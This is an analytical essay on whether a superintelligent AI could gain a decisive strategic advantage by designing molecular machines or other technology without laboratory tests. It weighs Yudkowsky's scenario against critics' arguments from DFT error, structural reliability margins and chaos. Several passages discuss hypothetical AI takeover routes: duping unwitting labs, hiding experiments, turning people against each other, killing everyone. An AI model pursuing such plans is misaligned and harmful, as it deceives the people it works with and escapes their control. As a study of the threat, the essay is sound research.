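# Whether technology an AI can design with confidence could give it a decisive advantage

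## Background: rapid invention, prediction and decisive advantage

In some arguments that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking, quickly invents something that lets it overpower everyone else. Laboratory work is slow and people may notice it, so the AI would have to do much of the inventing by calculation, predicting how a device will behave before anybody builds it. How far such prediction can go depends on physics and computing as much as on AI. People were already debating this in the 1980s and 1990s, when the engineer Eric Drexler proposed factories that would use molecular machines to build products with atomic precision.

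The usual term for what the AI would supposedly gain is a "decisive strategic advantage", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's test was complete world domination, which in practice means having enough power to prevail over all opposition combined. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the holder may also have to withstand every later attack. An AI that wrecked both civilisation and itself would cause a catastrophe without ever having held a decisive strategic advantage.

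The speed of an AI's improvement matters because rivals can catch up. Govind Pimpale, who traces the history of the idea in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, compares the first superintelligence to the United States just after the Second World War, when it alone had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers argued for a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. Once the Soviet Union had its own bombers and then missiles, the United States became less and less able to strike without massive retaliation. An AI that went from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks might reach technology otherwise decades away before its rivals had advanced. If this takes months or years, several projects may be making similar progress at the same time, and secrets have time to leak. Pimpale expects language models to improve at the slower pace,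 and therefore thinks a decisive advantage is less likely.

The best-known example of rapid invention comes from *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In his scenario, an AI with internet access designs molecular machines, gets unwitting people to make the first ones, and uses each generation to build a more capable one until it can kill everybody at once. Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound" model, meaning that a real superintelligence would find a plan at least as good. The plan depends on one-shot design, in which each important part has to work the first time, with no new experiments beforehand.

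### Why known laws do not give known devices

An AI could attempt this using known physics. Quantum mechanics already covers the behaviour of ordinary molecules and solids. Its central equation, Schrödinger's, is short but hard to solve for a particular object. Because electrons repel one another, a calculation can't treat them one at a time and has to describe every possible arrangement of all of them together, using a mathematical object called the wavefunction.

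The storage needed for a wavefunction grows exponentially with the number of electrons. On a grid with K points in each of the three directions of space, the wavefunction of one electron takes K^3 numbers to write down, and the joint wavefunction of N electrons takes K^(3N). The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. Even on a crude grid with ten points in each direction, just storing its wavefunction, without calculating it, would take 10^84 numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

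Physicists therefore solve an easier problem, usually with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method for computing how electrons behave in molecules and solids. Instead of the full wavefunction, DFT uses the electron density, which is the average concentration of electrons at each point in space. The density depends on three coordinates however many electrons there are, and the calculation can treat each electron as if it moved separately in a field that the others help to create. The method would be exact for a system's lowest-energy state with the right formula for one remaining term, which accounts for the subtler ways electrons avoid one another. Nobody has that formula in usable form, so every practical DFT calculation uses an approximation.

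DFT saves an enormous amount of computation. The time for a typical calculation grows as the cube of the number of electrons, so if a hundred electrons take a minute, a thousand take most of a day and ten thousand take about two years. That is slow, but far more feasible than anything on the scale of 10^84. DFT also loses accuracy, by an amount that depends on the question. The simplest common approximation gets the distances between atoms in a solid roughly right, but it is often wrong by a factor of two on the band gap, the range of energies that electrons in a crystal cannot have. The band gap sets the colour of an LED and helps to determine how a transistor works. A faster computer does not reduce these errors, because they come from the approximation, and the better approximations in use tend to need more computation.

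For example, researchers working with Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists who took up Drexler's ideas, used DFT to study a tool tip meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and let go. They computed the energy of the system with the tip above the surface, in contact with it, and withdrawn. In their calculations, contact was energetically favourable, so the atoms would bond to the surface readily. Withdrawal was harder, because the tip could reach a lower energy by taking the carbon back with it. titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, reviewed this work from the standpoint of a computational physicist and found its methods reasonable. But the one experimental group in the project spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few poor images of its surface, so it never tested the prediction. The obstacle was preparing the samples and the microscope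 tip, which the energy calculation did not cover.

Another obstacle to predicting a device from physical laws is missing information about its materials, which better algorithms cannot supply. Calculations for silicon normally describe perfect silicon, but a real piece has impurities, defects, and a particular temperature and history. A designer who does not know these details cannot predict the piece's exact behaviour, even with a perfect solution of the equations.

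### The order of the debate

Molecular machines depend on forces and reactions that computational methods that are practical to run often predict wrongly. The errors can be larger than the energy differences that decide whether a reaction goes the right way, and they compound in a plan with several untested stages. Sceptics of the Yudkowsky scenario conclude that an AI would have to experiment, which would take time and might reveal what it was doing.

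One reply from defenders is that present computing methods are only the ones people have found so far. Yudkowsky recalls critics who once doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without planet-sized computers. They grew quieter after AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts folded shapes well. The example shows that a problem can have a good shortcut even when the direct calculation is hopeless. It is weaker evidence about one-shot design, because AlphaFold learned from many protein structures that laboratories had already measured, and nobody has a comparable collection for machine parts that do not exist.

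Drexler's reply predates most of the recent objections and does not depend on better algorithms. He argues that a designer only needs to be able to model some systems, as long as a few of them are useful and can be built. For example, it is hard to predict the shape of an arbitrary natural protein, but a protein designer can choose among a vast number of possible sequences and look for one whose shape is easy to predict. The model can also be inexact, as long as the design's tolerances cover its known errors.

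The reply is an example of what Drexler named exploratory engineering, which means finding out what known physical law permits before the means to build it exist. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering* (2010), exploratory design leads to an understanding of what some future factory could produce, rather than to a product as ordinary design does. Drexler's favourite precedent is the rocket. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* reproduces a passage in which he recalls that early in the twentieth century nobody had the metalworking or the expertise to build a large space vehicle. But the physics of rocket propulsion was well understood, and engineers could estimate the strength and weight of big aluminium structures. Those who studied the matter were rightly confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit.

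The essay *Theoretical Applied Science*, named after Drexler's more formal term for the method, restricts it to mature and well-verified physics. This rules out wormholes, because the theory behind them is too new, and a dramatic breakthrough in weather forecasting, because that would take new science and not just new engineering. Drexler applied the method to molecular machinery in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), which includes an appendix on questions about the method, such as how a designer can have confidence in a result while leaving out much of the detail.

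Sceptics can accept all of this and still object. Engineers have long looked for places where prediction is easy, because failures are expensive. If they have found most of them, people already exploit the physics that anyone can predict with confidence, and an AI that keeps to it will produce good versions of familiar things. Anything powerful enough to overturn the balance of power would have to come from a different design regime (a range of materials, sizes, temperatures, speeds and forces with its own dominant physical effects), and one where predictions are poor. According to this exclusion argument, defenders restrict the AI to what it can model, and that restriction excludes whatever would have been decisive.

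*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* makes a related argument from electronics. A complicated circuit board designed by an experienced engineer has a good chance of working the first time, because its chips are made to behave very predictably when used as specified. Nanomachine designers have no such stock of well-studied parts. This claim is weaker than the exclusion argument, since a few years of laboratory work might supply the parts. The example also gives the defenders some support, because the circuit board was a new arrangement that nobody had to test in advance.

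Drexler's own account of nanotechnology suggests where the exclusion argument is most open to attack. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), he sees a gradient between "soft" and "hard" systems. Soft systems assemble themselves in solution out of proteins and similar molecules, and are fairly simple to make with current techniques but difficult to design. Hard systems, built of stiff materials such as diamond, are simple to design, but nobody can make them yet. If that is right, there is at least one predictable regime that people haven't exploited because they lacked the tools, as was once true of orbit. But an AI starting from today's laboratories would have to go through the soft systems first, so it would face the difficulty of prediction at the beginning. Drexler has since become more hopeful about that stage, arguing in *AI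 has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that deep learning has produced breakthroughs in protein engineering and so opened a path to molecular machinery.

### Possible, designable without tests, decisive

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether a technology is possible, whether anyone could design it without tests, and whether it would be decisive. Exploratory engineering addresses only the first. When it succeeds, it sets a lower bound on what finished machines could do. Yudkowsky's scenario relies on that bound, but it also needs a bound on how quickly and with how few trials an AI could develop the machines, which exploratory engineering does not provide.

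Opinion is divided on whether even Drexler's central case is possible. The economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013), says Drexler is absolutely right that physical law allows it. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* found little consensus on whether such manufacturing is feasible, or on how or when anyone might develop it.

Designing without tests is a much stronger requirement, and Drexler did not claim to meet it. He described to Open Philanthropy a series of steps in which simple molecular devices help to build more capable ones. He did not expect the mature factories within ten years, though he thought a well-organised effort might manage it. One advantage he saw in the early devices was that researchers could test new chemical designs almost immediately, which does not support doing without tests. Yudkowsky's side has also moved somewhat away from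 the idea that an AI could get a design right the first time without experiments. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a supplement to the book that Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, grants that an AI would need some time for physical experiments, but argues that the delay would probably not hinder a superintelligence much. The dispute is then about how long the experiments would take, rather than whether an AI could skip them. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* observes that almost nobody is trying to estimate how long a given AI would need to develop a given technology.

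A technology can be possible, and even quick to design, without being decisive. Hanson is the most useful critic on this point because he accepts the physics of advanced nanotechnology. He objects that Drexler gives no argument that it would arrive suddenly, beyond the fact that whoever had it could do many things fast. The speed of jet aircraft, he argues, doesn't show that the first nation with any industry could have taken over the world. The early stages of a technology are usually much less impressive than the late ones, and rivals go through them too. Hanson guessed that the world had come between 10% and 30% of the way to full nanotechnology in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, which would leave one to three centuries to go. That guess assumes human researchers working at their usual pace, and it would not hold if an AI could do the same research much faster. Even so, a new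 weapon would be decisive only if its victims could not respond effectively. Pimpale notes that against a nuclear power, this means removing its ability to retaliate or being willing to bear the retaliation.

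## The argument stated premise by premise

The exclusion argument has four premises:

1. Rapid invention requires designs that work with little testing.
2. Only some design regimes are predictable enough for that.
3. People already exploit those regimes.
4. What remains unexploited in them would not be decisive.

If all four premises are true, an AI cannot rapidly get a decisive technology from conservative design, that is, from choosing structures with enough margin to work despite the known errors in the model.

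This argument is a reconstruction from several critics of Yudkowsky's scenario, most of whom were writing about molecular machines rather than technology in general. No single author has set it out this way. The critics argue for the first two premises in some detail, but they assert the third only in passing and the fourth only for one technology.

A regime is "predictable enough", or reliably modelable, if prediction errors are smaller than the margins that can be built into a design. This depends on the design as well as the physics. A beam three times as strong as it has to be will survive a 50% error in the calculated load, but when the direction of a chemical reaction depends on a small energy difference, even a small error in the calculated energies can reverse the predicted direction.

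"Little testing" also has to mean the same amount in premises 1 and 2. If "rapid" means within a week, there is time for hardly any testing, and very few regimes are predictable enough. If it means within two years, an AI with a good laboratory could run thousands of experiments and use many more regimes. The sensible limit is the time rivals or governments would need to notice and respond, which is hard to estimate in advance.

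The argument depends mostly on premise 4. If a rapid design has to come from a reliably modelable regime, and nothing new in such regimes would be decisive, then the conclusion follows whether or not people already exploit them. The claim that people do is mainly a reason to believe premise 4, because after a century of work on a regime, the ideas left in it are more likely to be improvements than revolutions. Finding a neglected but predictable regime would remove the main reason for accepting the conclusion, though it would not refute it. Premise 4 also has to hold for every new architecture, meaning a new arrangement of components whose individual behaviour is already well understood. This makes it a very broad claim, since engineers can combine familiar parts in an enormous number of ways.

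### Who supplies which premise

The case for premise 1 comes mostly from titotal, who in an earlier essay divided Yudkowsky's plan into five steps and asked whether an AI could do each one within the first few tries and with almost no experiments. titotal thought persuading a laboratory to help would be easy, but designing proteins that would assemble into a working first-stage factory looked unlikely. Getting that factory to build a second one might take several attempts, though mistakes there would do little harm. Predicting a weapon's effect on every human body and coordinating a strike across the planet looked infeasible. titotal gave a probability above 99% that at least one step would need substantial experiments.

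The same essay illustrates how experiments would slow the AI down and expose it. If the proteins failed to form a factory, the AI might have to acquire a building, hire staff and maintain a cover story to find out what went wrong. A molecular factory would speed up the experiments, but the AI would not have one yet.

The 99% is one physicist's guess about one plan. titotal did not think it ruled out world domination by an AI, and suggested studying other routes, such as engineered viruses, in the same way.

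The fullest source for premise 2 is *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* (2023), posted under the handle dankrad. In the discussion below the essay, dankrad compares the lack of well-studied nanoscale parts to an earlier gap in particle physics. Physicists had to build accelerators to learn how matter behaves at high energies, because they could not learn this from random noise in other measurements. Similarly, a designer of new molecular machinery would need measurements of those particular molecules. dankrad doubts that even 10,000 parallel attempts would be enough, because the necessary data does not exist anywhere.

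The head of a company trying to build molecular nanotechnology made a similar case in a comment on titotal's nanobot article. An AI could try to learn a better model of molecular reactions from published results, but some of those results are wrong, and a great many models might fit the rest about equally well. Without a laboratory, the AI could not tell which model to trust.

The company head also comes closest to stating premise 3. Another participant had suggested that a superintelligence could look for restricted domains where simpler regularities hold, which is essentially Drexler's strategy. The company head answered that human engineers are already very good at finding them and that this is not the limiting factor. His answer is plausible because he does this work, but it is a single remark, with no survey of what engineers have tried.

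Premise 4 has the least support. The company head claimed that every molecular design with a large advantage over biology or existing materials depends on van der Waals forces, which are weak attractions between nearby molecules. Less computationally demanding calculations often handle these forces badly. If the claim is right, the useful part of molecular manufacturing depends on physics that is predicted badly. But that would be a finding about one technology, and none of these critics argues that every decisive technology must depend on badly predicted physics.

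The same person also concedes to Drexler that AI could greatly speed up the design of nanoscale machine parts, provided the parts are rigid and large enough, and move slowly enough, that mechanical forces do not make or break chemical bonds. Fast, simple calculations work for such parts, but making them requires reactions that those calculations cannot predict. The exclusion argument is therefore best understood as a claim about the whole route from today's tools to a finished device. A machine whose operation is easy to predict is not a counterexample if the only way to build it involves chemistry that nobody can predict.

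### Strong and weak forms

The strong version of the exclusion argument is that no design that would give an AI a decisive advantage can be modeled reliably. The weak version is that designs meeting both conditions are rare and hard to find. A single counterexample would refute only the strong version.

A commenter on dankrad's essay made nearly the same distinction, suspecting that dankrad had confused obstacles that would often stop an AI with obstacles that would always stop it. An AI choosing from a vast range of possible designs needs only one that works. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, an essay by a self-described non-expert in physics, takes this further, arguing that there are so many possible designs that a proof that nothing like Drexler's machines can work would have to be very robust, and that designers could probably find a way around most plausible-looking objections.

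The size of the design space matters less than this suggests, because designs do not fail independently if the same physics defeats all of them. If ten million designs each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of working, the chance that all of them fail would be about 1 in 22,000. But inventors have drawn up many perpetual-motion machines, and the laws of thermodynamics rule out every one. To defend the strong form, a sceptic would need a comparably general obstacle. The difficulty of computing weak forces and reactions is a candidate for molecular machines, but nobody in this debate has proposed one for technology in general.

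Yudkowsky answers dankrad by recalling that in 2008 he claimed only that a superintelligence could predict the structure of proteins specially chosen because they fold in an especially predictable way, an easier problem than the one AlphaFold 2 later tackled. dankrad replies that proteins were already a simplified case, because they consist of a few standard building blocks, and that someone who knows a protein's shape still does not know what it will do. Neither identifies a decisive design that an AI could find this way.

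The most concrete candidate for a counterexample to the strong form is a robotic factory that can build copies of itself. *If Drexler Is Wrong* points out that such factories would have much the same practical effect as self-replicating nanobots. It cites an estimate that they could double in number about every five weeks, or grow more than a thousandfold in a year. The parts would be motors, machine tools and computers, which engineers predict well, so the factory would be a new architecture in a familiar regime. If it worked with little testing and proved decisive, the strong form would be false, but neither condition is certain. One reader of the essay observed that real machine shops depend on the wider economy for electronics and other parts they cannot make, and guessed that replicating the rest of a shop's equipment would take around five years.

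The weak form would still hold if someone built a working robot factory, but it offers less reassurance. The rarity of a design is a problem only if searching for it takes a lot of time or resources, and where designs can be modeled reliably, most of the search is calculation. titotal describes how materials scientists already search this way on a small scale. They start with hundreds or thousands of candidate materials, discard perhaps 90% using a rough simulation, test the rest with more demanding simulations, and make only the last few in a laboratory. An AI could do the same with far more candidates. The weak form is therefore reassuring only if the search would be slow even for an AI, and the critics don't estimate how long it would take.

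Failed examples do give the weak form some support. In the discussion of titotal's article, one commenter imagined a passenger who insists that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are sound, the passenger predicts that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The passenger may still be right, but listeners should become a little less confident in the prediction. Another commenter objected that the original worry was sabotage, and that the boilers were only an illustration. Yudkowsky's scenario was also an illustration, since he offered it as a lower bound. But people usually illustrate a claim with their clearest example, so its failure should still count somewhat against the claim.

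### What the conclusion leaves open

Neither form of the argument implies that an AI could never build such technology. dankrad claims only that people could delay self-replicating nanobots by years if they tried, and lists developments that might change that over several decades, including more automated factories, better robots and quantum computers. The company head expects the technology to take years of laboratory work, whether a human or a machine does it, and runs a business that depends on the technology being possible. Answering questions about the nanobot article, titotal put the chance that a self-copying diamond-based factory is possible even in principle at 10% at most. But titotal was more than 95% confident that some self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria is possible if designers can use any material.

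The conclusion also does not apply to an AI that runs experiments, whether openly for its owners or in secret. dankrad thinks secrecy would be difficult because the AI needs knowledge so specific to nanomachines that it could not get it from experiments on unrelated subjects. Others may think an AI could disguise the work, but that is a disagreement about detection rather than physics.

The argument also doesn't cover power gained without new technology. dankrad says that AIs don't need nanobots to take control of people and institutions, and that much less capable systems could probably do it by using humans against one another. Such an AI would still depend on some of those humans. dankrad also believes there are far easier ways than nanobots to kill everyone, but that most of them would leave the AI with nobody to supply its chips and electricity. If the AI is to last, a decisive technology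 has to replace human industry as well as defeat human opposition.

### Where the two sides disagree

In May 2023 a writer who shares Yudkowsky's outlook proposed sorting such disagreements along two axes: how much the laws of physics permit, and how tractable those possibilities are for a superintelligence that starts with an internet connection and existing human technology. Tractability includes the time, data and experiments the superintelligence would need. The writer placed Yudkowsky high on both axes. His critics mostly agree with him about what is possible, at least for self-replicating machines of some kind, but rate tractability much lower than he does.

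A problem's tractability depends on both how much thinking and how much measurement it takes. The company head and another commenter debated whether ten thousand of the smartest engineers and scientists could design working nanotechnology if they had perfect memories, a billion years to think and about 10^30 computer operations, but could not run any useful experiments. The other commenter guessed there was a 40% chance they could. The company head said absolutely not, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers somebody is holding up behind their back. More thinking does not help with that, because nothing the guesser can see depends on the answer.

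Molecular machines are probably easier to predict than the hidden fingers. Quantum mechanics and a century of chemical measurements constrain how a new molecule will behave, but it is unclear whether they constrain it tightly enough to design such machines with confidence. The commenter who guessed 40% added that the same team, given only the knowledge of 1900, could probably have designed aeroplanes and rockets that worked the first time. The company head called this hindsight, because everybody now knows that those inventions were achievable.

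Premise 4 does not fit on either axis. One reader of the May 2023 post suggested a third axis for how hard it is to take over the world. The post's author thought this would mostly follow from the other two, while the reader thought it was almost entirely independent. For the exclusion argument, the reader has the better case. Whether a device is possible and how many tests it needs are questions about the device, but whether it is decisive depends on what everyone else has and how they respond. Hanson can therefore accept the physics of advanced nanotechnology and still doubt that its first developer would dominate everyone else.

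## What makes a design regime reliably modelable

Structural engineers have a standard way of comparing prediction error with margin. They treat both the load on a part and the part's capacity, the largest load it can bear, as uncertain numbers. Each has a mean and a standard deviation (σ), which is roughly how far the true value tends to lie from the mean. The part fails if the load turns out to be greater than the capacity. The reliability index, β, is the gap between the two means divided by their combined uncertainty:

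β = (mean capacity − mean load) / √(σ² of capacity + σ² of load)

The University of British Columbia's *Slides on The Basic Reliability Problem* (2024) credit the formula to a 1969 paper by C. A. Cornell. If load and capacity vary independently and each follows a normal distribution, β gives the probability of failure directly. According to Duke University's *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026), a β of 1.28 means a one in ten chance of failure, 3.09 one in a thousand, and 4.75 one in a million.

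Suppose that the load is 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the designer's model predicts capacity with a standard deviation of 20%. A part with a predicted capacity of 1.2 looks strong enough. But 20% of 1.2 is 0.24, which is more than the gap of 0.2 between capacity and load, and the part has about a 22% chance of failing. A stronger part is much safer, even though the model is no more accurate than before:

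| Predicted capacity | β | Chance that one part fails | Chance that 100 parts all work, if their errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.77 | 22% | practically zero |
| 2.0 | 2.43 | 0.8% | 46% |
| 3.0 | 3.29 | 0.05% | 95% |

What matters, then, is how much excess capacity the designer can afford, since extra strength usually costs weight, speed or efficiency.

Extra margin also helps less and less when the error is proportional to capacity. In this example the uncertainty is always 20% of the capacity, so it grows as the part gets stronger, and β can never exceed 1/0.2, or 5. A β of 5 corresponds to a failure rate of about one in 3.5 million, which is fine for most purposes. If the model's error were 50%, β could not exceed 2, and at least 2.3% of parts would fail however strong the designer made them.

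The ceiling comes partly from the bell curve, which allows a small chance that a part's real capacity is zero or negative. Duke University also gives a version of the index for lognormal quantities, which are always positive and whose logarithms follow a bell curve. In that version, β keeps rising by about the same amount each time the capacity doubles. The weakest part in the table fails about 22% of the time in both versions, but the strongest part's failure rate falls from one in 2,000 to one in 2 million in the lognormal version.

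Choosing between those two figures requires knowing how often the model makes very large errors. *Annex C*, a guide to reliability analysis from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), notes that results can be very sensitive to this tail of the distribution. Designers learn about the tail by comparing many predictions with real parts. Someone designing a wholly new kind of part lacks these comparisons, so they can be confident that a large margin helps but can't reliably estimate the remaining risk.

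### Many parts, one model

The last column of the table is for a machine that needs all 100 of its parts and has no spares. If the errors are independent, the chance that the machine works is the chance that one part works, raised to the 100th power. With a failure rate of 0.8% per part, the machine is more likely to fail than to work.

Larger machines need much more reliable parts. For a 95% chance that a million parts all work, each part needs a β of about 5.3. With a 20% error and bell-curve uncertainties, that is above the ceiling on β, so no amount of extra strength would be enough. The designer would need a better model, or a machine that keeps working when some of its parts fail.

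But the errors are unlikely to be independent if one model produced all the predictions. A model that overestimates the strength of one part will probably overestimate the strength of similar parts too. JCSS gives limits for a machine that needs every part to work. Its chance of failure is at least that of its least reliable part, and at most the sum of the chances for all the parts. For 100 parts with a capacity of 2.0, the machine's chance of failure is between 0.8% and 77%. It is 0.8% if the parts all work or all fail together.

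Shared error can therefore make a first attempt more likely to succeed than a calculation that assumes independence suggests, but it removes the protection that spares provide. If two parts can do the same job and each has an independent 0.8% chance of failing, both will fail only about once in 16,000 cases. If they share the same error, the spare fails whenever the original does, and the risk of losing both is still 0.8%. An AI that prepares ten alternative designs with one faulty model has the same problem.

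The calculation also assumes that the model is right on average. If it overestimates every strength by a factor of two, parts with a predicted capacity of 2.0 have a mean capacity of 1.0. About half of them will fail, and the machine has no realistic chance of working.

A consistent error like this is the easiest kind to correct, though, because a few measurements reveal it for every part. Engineers describe model error by the ratio of actual to predicted value, which they estimate from experiments or a more detailed model. JCSS distinguishes this uncertainty, which better methods and more data can reduce, from real variation between parts, which engineers can change only by changing the parts, for instance by using another grade of steel.

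### Quantities that tolerate error and quantities that do not

Predictions of chemical reaction rates are much more sensitive to small errors than predictions of a beam's strength. Molecules have to get over an energy barrier to react, and the rate is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier and kT measures the energy of thermal motion. At room temperature kT is about 0.026 electronvolts (eV), so an error of 0.1 eV in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 48. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes about 3.6 eV, so 0.1 eV is less than 3% of a typical bond energy.

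Reactions can still have margins for error. Suppose a molecule can react either as the designer wants or in a way that ruins the product. If the barrier to the wanted reaction is calculated to be 0.05 eV lower, that reaction should be about seven times faster. An error of 0.1 eV in the calculated difference could reverse this and make the unwanted reaction seven times faster. If the calculated difference is 0.5 eV, the same error still leaves the wanted reaction about five million times faster. A designer who can choose among reactions can look for differences this large, as Drexler's strategy requires, provided that some of those reactions are useful.

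The same approximation can be excellent for one property and poor for another. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang et al., 2025) compared several functionals, the approximate formulas that DFT calculations use for the term nobody knows exactly. B3LYP, a functional popular among chemists, had an average error of between 0.004 and 0.007 ångströms for the lengths of bonds between light atoms. Such bonds are mostly 1 to 1.5 ångströms long, so the error is around half a percent or less. On a standard set of reaction barriers, B3LYP's average error was 5.1 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), or 0.22 eV, which corresponds to a factor of about 5,000 in the rate.

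B3LYP would therefore be reasonable for working out the shape of a rigid molecule but bad for predicting how quickly the molecule forms. The head of the nanotechnology company described this difficulty, in which simple calculations cover how a finished machine operates but not the chemistry needed to build it.

### The band gap

titotal's main example of hard prediction was the band gap. Given the crystal structure and composition of any material, how long would it take to calculate the gap to within 1%? titotal's answer was that current methods could not guarantee this in any practical amount of time.

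The local density approximation (LDA), a simple form of DFT, often makes the band gap too small by a factor of two. It treats the electrons around each point as if they belonged to a uniform cloud. A more accurate method, GW, calculates how the surrounding electrons rearrange themselves and partly cancel the repulsion between any two electrons. The faster version of GW applies this as a single correction to a DFT result, and titotal found errors of 20% or more. The full version repeats the calculation until its input and output agree, but was still off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

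titotal took these comparisons from van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev, in *Quasiparticle Self-Consistent GW Theory* (2006). Their results for gallium arsenide, a common semiconductor, show how much the choice of method matters. The measured gap is 1.52 eV. LDA gives 0.21 eV, the one-step GW correction gives 1.29 eV, and the full calculation gives 1.77 eV.

GW is also much slower. Its computing time grows as N⁴, where N is the number of electrons, while LDA's grows as N³. Titotal calculated that if LDA takes a minute for 100 electrons and the methods differ only in this scaling, GW would take 100 minutes for 100 electrons, about two years for 1,000, and about 19,000 years for 10,000.

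These figures are strong evidence against being able to predict every property of every material, but an inventor doesn't need to. An error of 0.3 eV in the band gap is roughly the difference between green and blue light, which matters a lot when designing an LED. But someone who only needs an electrical insulator can choose a material with a predicted gap of 6 eV and ignore the error. titotal's question is hard partly because it specifies an arbitrary material and 1% accuracy, which rules out choosing an easier material or allowing a margin.

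### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Band-gap calculations have improved since 2006, when van Schilfgaarde and colleagues noticed that full GW had a highly systematic tendency to overestimate gaps. They traced this to the method's neglect of the attraction between an excited electron and the vacancy it leaves behind. Later theorists added that effect. *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) compared both versions with measured gaps. Full GW without the addition was about 15% too high, and the addition removed most of the bias.

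On the 94 materials with results from every method, the improved version had an average error of 0.30 eV, compared with 0.58 and 0.82 eV for two of the best DFT functionals. This is real progress, but silicon's gap is about 1.1 eV, so 1% accuracy would mean an error of about 0.01 eV.

The calculation was sometimes more reliable than the recorded measurement. For beryllium selenide, the dataset listed an experimental gap of 5.5 eV, while the improved method gave 3.98 eV. A later experiment had found 3.8 eV, and the first one had probably measured a different transition between energy levels. An AI with methods this good could correct some mistakes in the published literature without a laboratory, which somewhat weakens the company head's worry that it could not tell which results to trust.

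For diamond, the improved method gives a band gap of 5.64 eV, close to the measured 5.5 eV, but Großmann and colleagues attribute the agreement to two errors that nearly cancel. Leaving out the vibration of the atoms makes the calculated gap about 0.4 eV too large, and another approximation makes it too small by a similar amount. The two errors might not cancel in a new material, so the close match for diamond is weaker evidence of the method's reliability than it looks.

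These calculations still take a lot of computing time. Großmann and colleagues' project used several million processor-hours. They wanted to test all 472 materials in an existing dataset, but had to limit their most accurate methods to crystals whose repeating unit has six atoms or fewer. Even then, the best method produced a usable answer for only 101 of 171 materials.

For molecules, machine learning has begun to improve accuracy without the usual increase in computing time. titotal had mentioned better approximations to the unknown term in DFT as one way this might happen. Luise and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, trained a neural network called Skala to supply that term. Its weighted average error on a standard collection of 55 chemical tests is 2.8 kcal/mol, compared with 3.2 for the best established functional they tested. That functional belongs to a slower class, which takes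 about three to six times as long to evaluate. Skala's computing time still grows as N³.

Chemists usually aim for an error below about 1 kcal/mol, which they call chemical accuracy. An error of 1 kcal/mol in a reaction barrier still puts the predicted rate off by a factor of about five. Skala reaches chemical accuracy for the energy needed to separate many small molecules into atoms. On the set of reaction barriers where B3LYP was off by 5.1 kcal/mol, Skala's average error is 1.75 kcal/mol, which reduces the error in the predicted rate from a factor of 5,000 to about 19. Some functionals that need more computation do slightly better on that set.

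Skala is a better precedent than AlphaFold for an AI working without a laboratory, because most of its training data came from other calculations. Luise and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all calculated with methods that are very accurate but too slow for large molecules. An AI with enough computing power could produce more such data by itself, but the data has to include the kinds of structures a prediction depends on. When the training set contained only molecules at rest and molecules in the middle of reacting, Skala predicted molecular shapes no better than fairly simple functionals do. It matched the best functionals after the researchers added about 20,000 slightly distorted molecules.

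The slow methods must also be accurate themselves, and they are least dependable where electrons interact so strongly that no single simple arrangement describes them even roughly. Luise and colleagues say that producing accurate data on such systems at scale will take scientific and computational advances. For compounds of transition metals such as iron and nickel, Skala currently performs about as well as established functionals. It also does not yet learn the weak van der Waals attractions between molecules, so it relies on a standard correction for them.

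Programmers have since been adding Skala to widely used simulation software. *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (2026) says the approximate term is still "the principal uncontrolled approximation" in practical simulations, meaning users have no systematic way to make its error as small as they like. More accurate methods exist, but they still require too much computation for routine simulations of many moving atoms. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026) extends the work from separate molecules to liquids and solids.

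titotal is right that there must be some limit to the accuracy anyone can get in a given amount of computing time, but nobody knows where it is. One reader of titotal's essay doubted that physicists would still be using GW for diamond after another century of work. titotal accepts that AlphaFold showed the limit for protein folding to be higher than people had thought, but replies that a different problem could be much harder. I expect an AI far better than people at mathematics to find better approximations, so the current error figures are a good guide only to the accuracy it would start with.

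### Chaos

Better approximations do not help much with chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the example of weather forecasts, which are fairly good for a few days but after about ten become worse than a guess from the local historical climate. If the error in a forecast doubled every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten days. Greater intelligence doesn't remove this limit, because no instrument is perfectly precise and quantum mechanics sets a minimum uncertainty.

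Drexler gives the example of pool balls in *Radical Abundance* (2013), a later book on molecular manufacturing. Almost anyone can learn to hit a ball straight into a pocket. But each collision between curved surfaces magnifies small errors in direction, and after about ten collisions the thermal motion of atoms would make the path random, even with perfect balls on a perfect table.

A designer can often keep unpredictable details from mattering. In Drexler's example, the flow in a water pipe is turbulent and nobody can predict its swirls, but their size is limited and the tap delivers water reliably. Engineers treat wind similarly. According to JCSS, the important quantity is often the largest load in a given period, such as a year or the lifetime of a building. A designer can estimate that load from past records and add a margin, without knowing when any particular gust will come.

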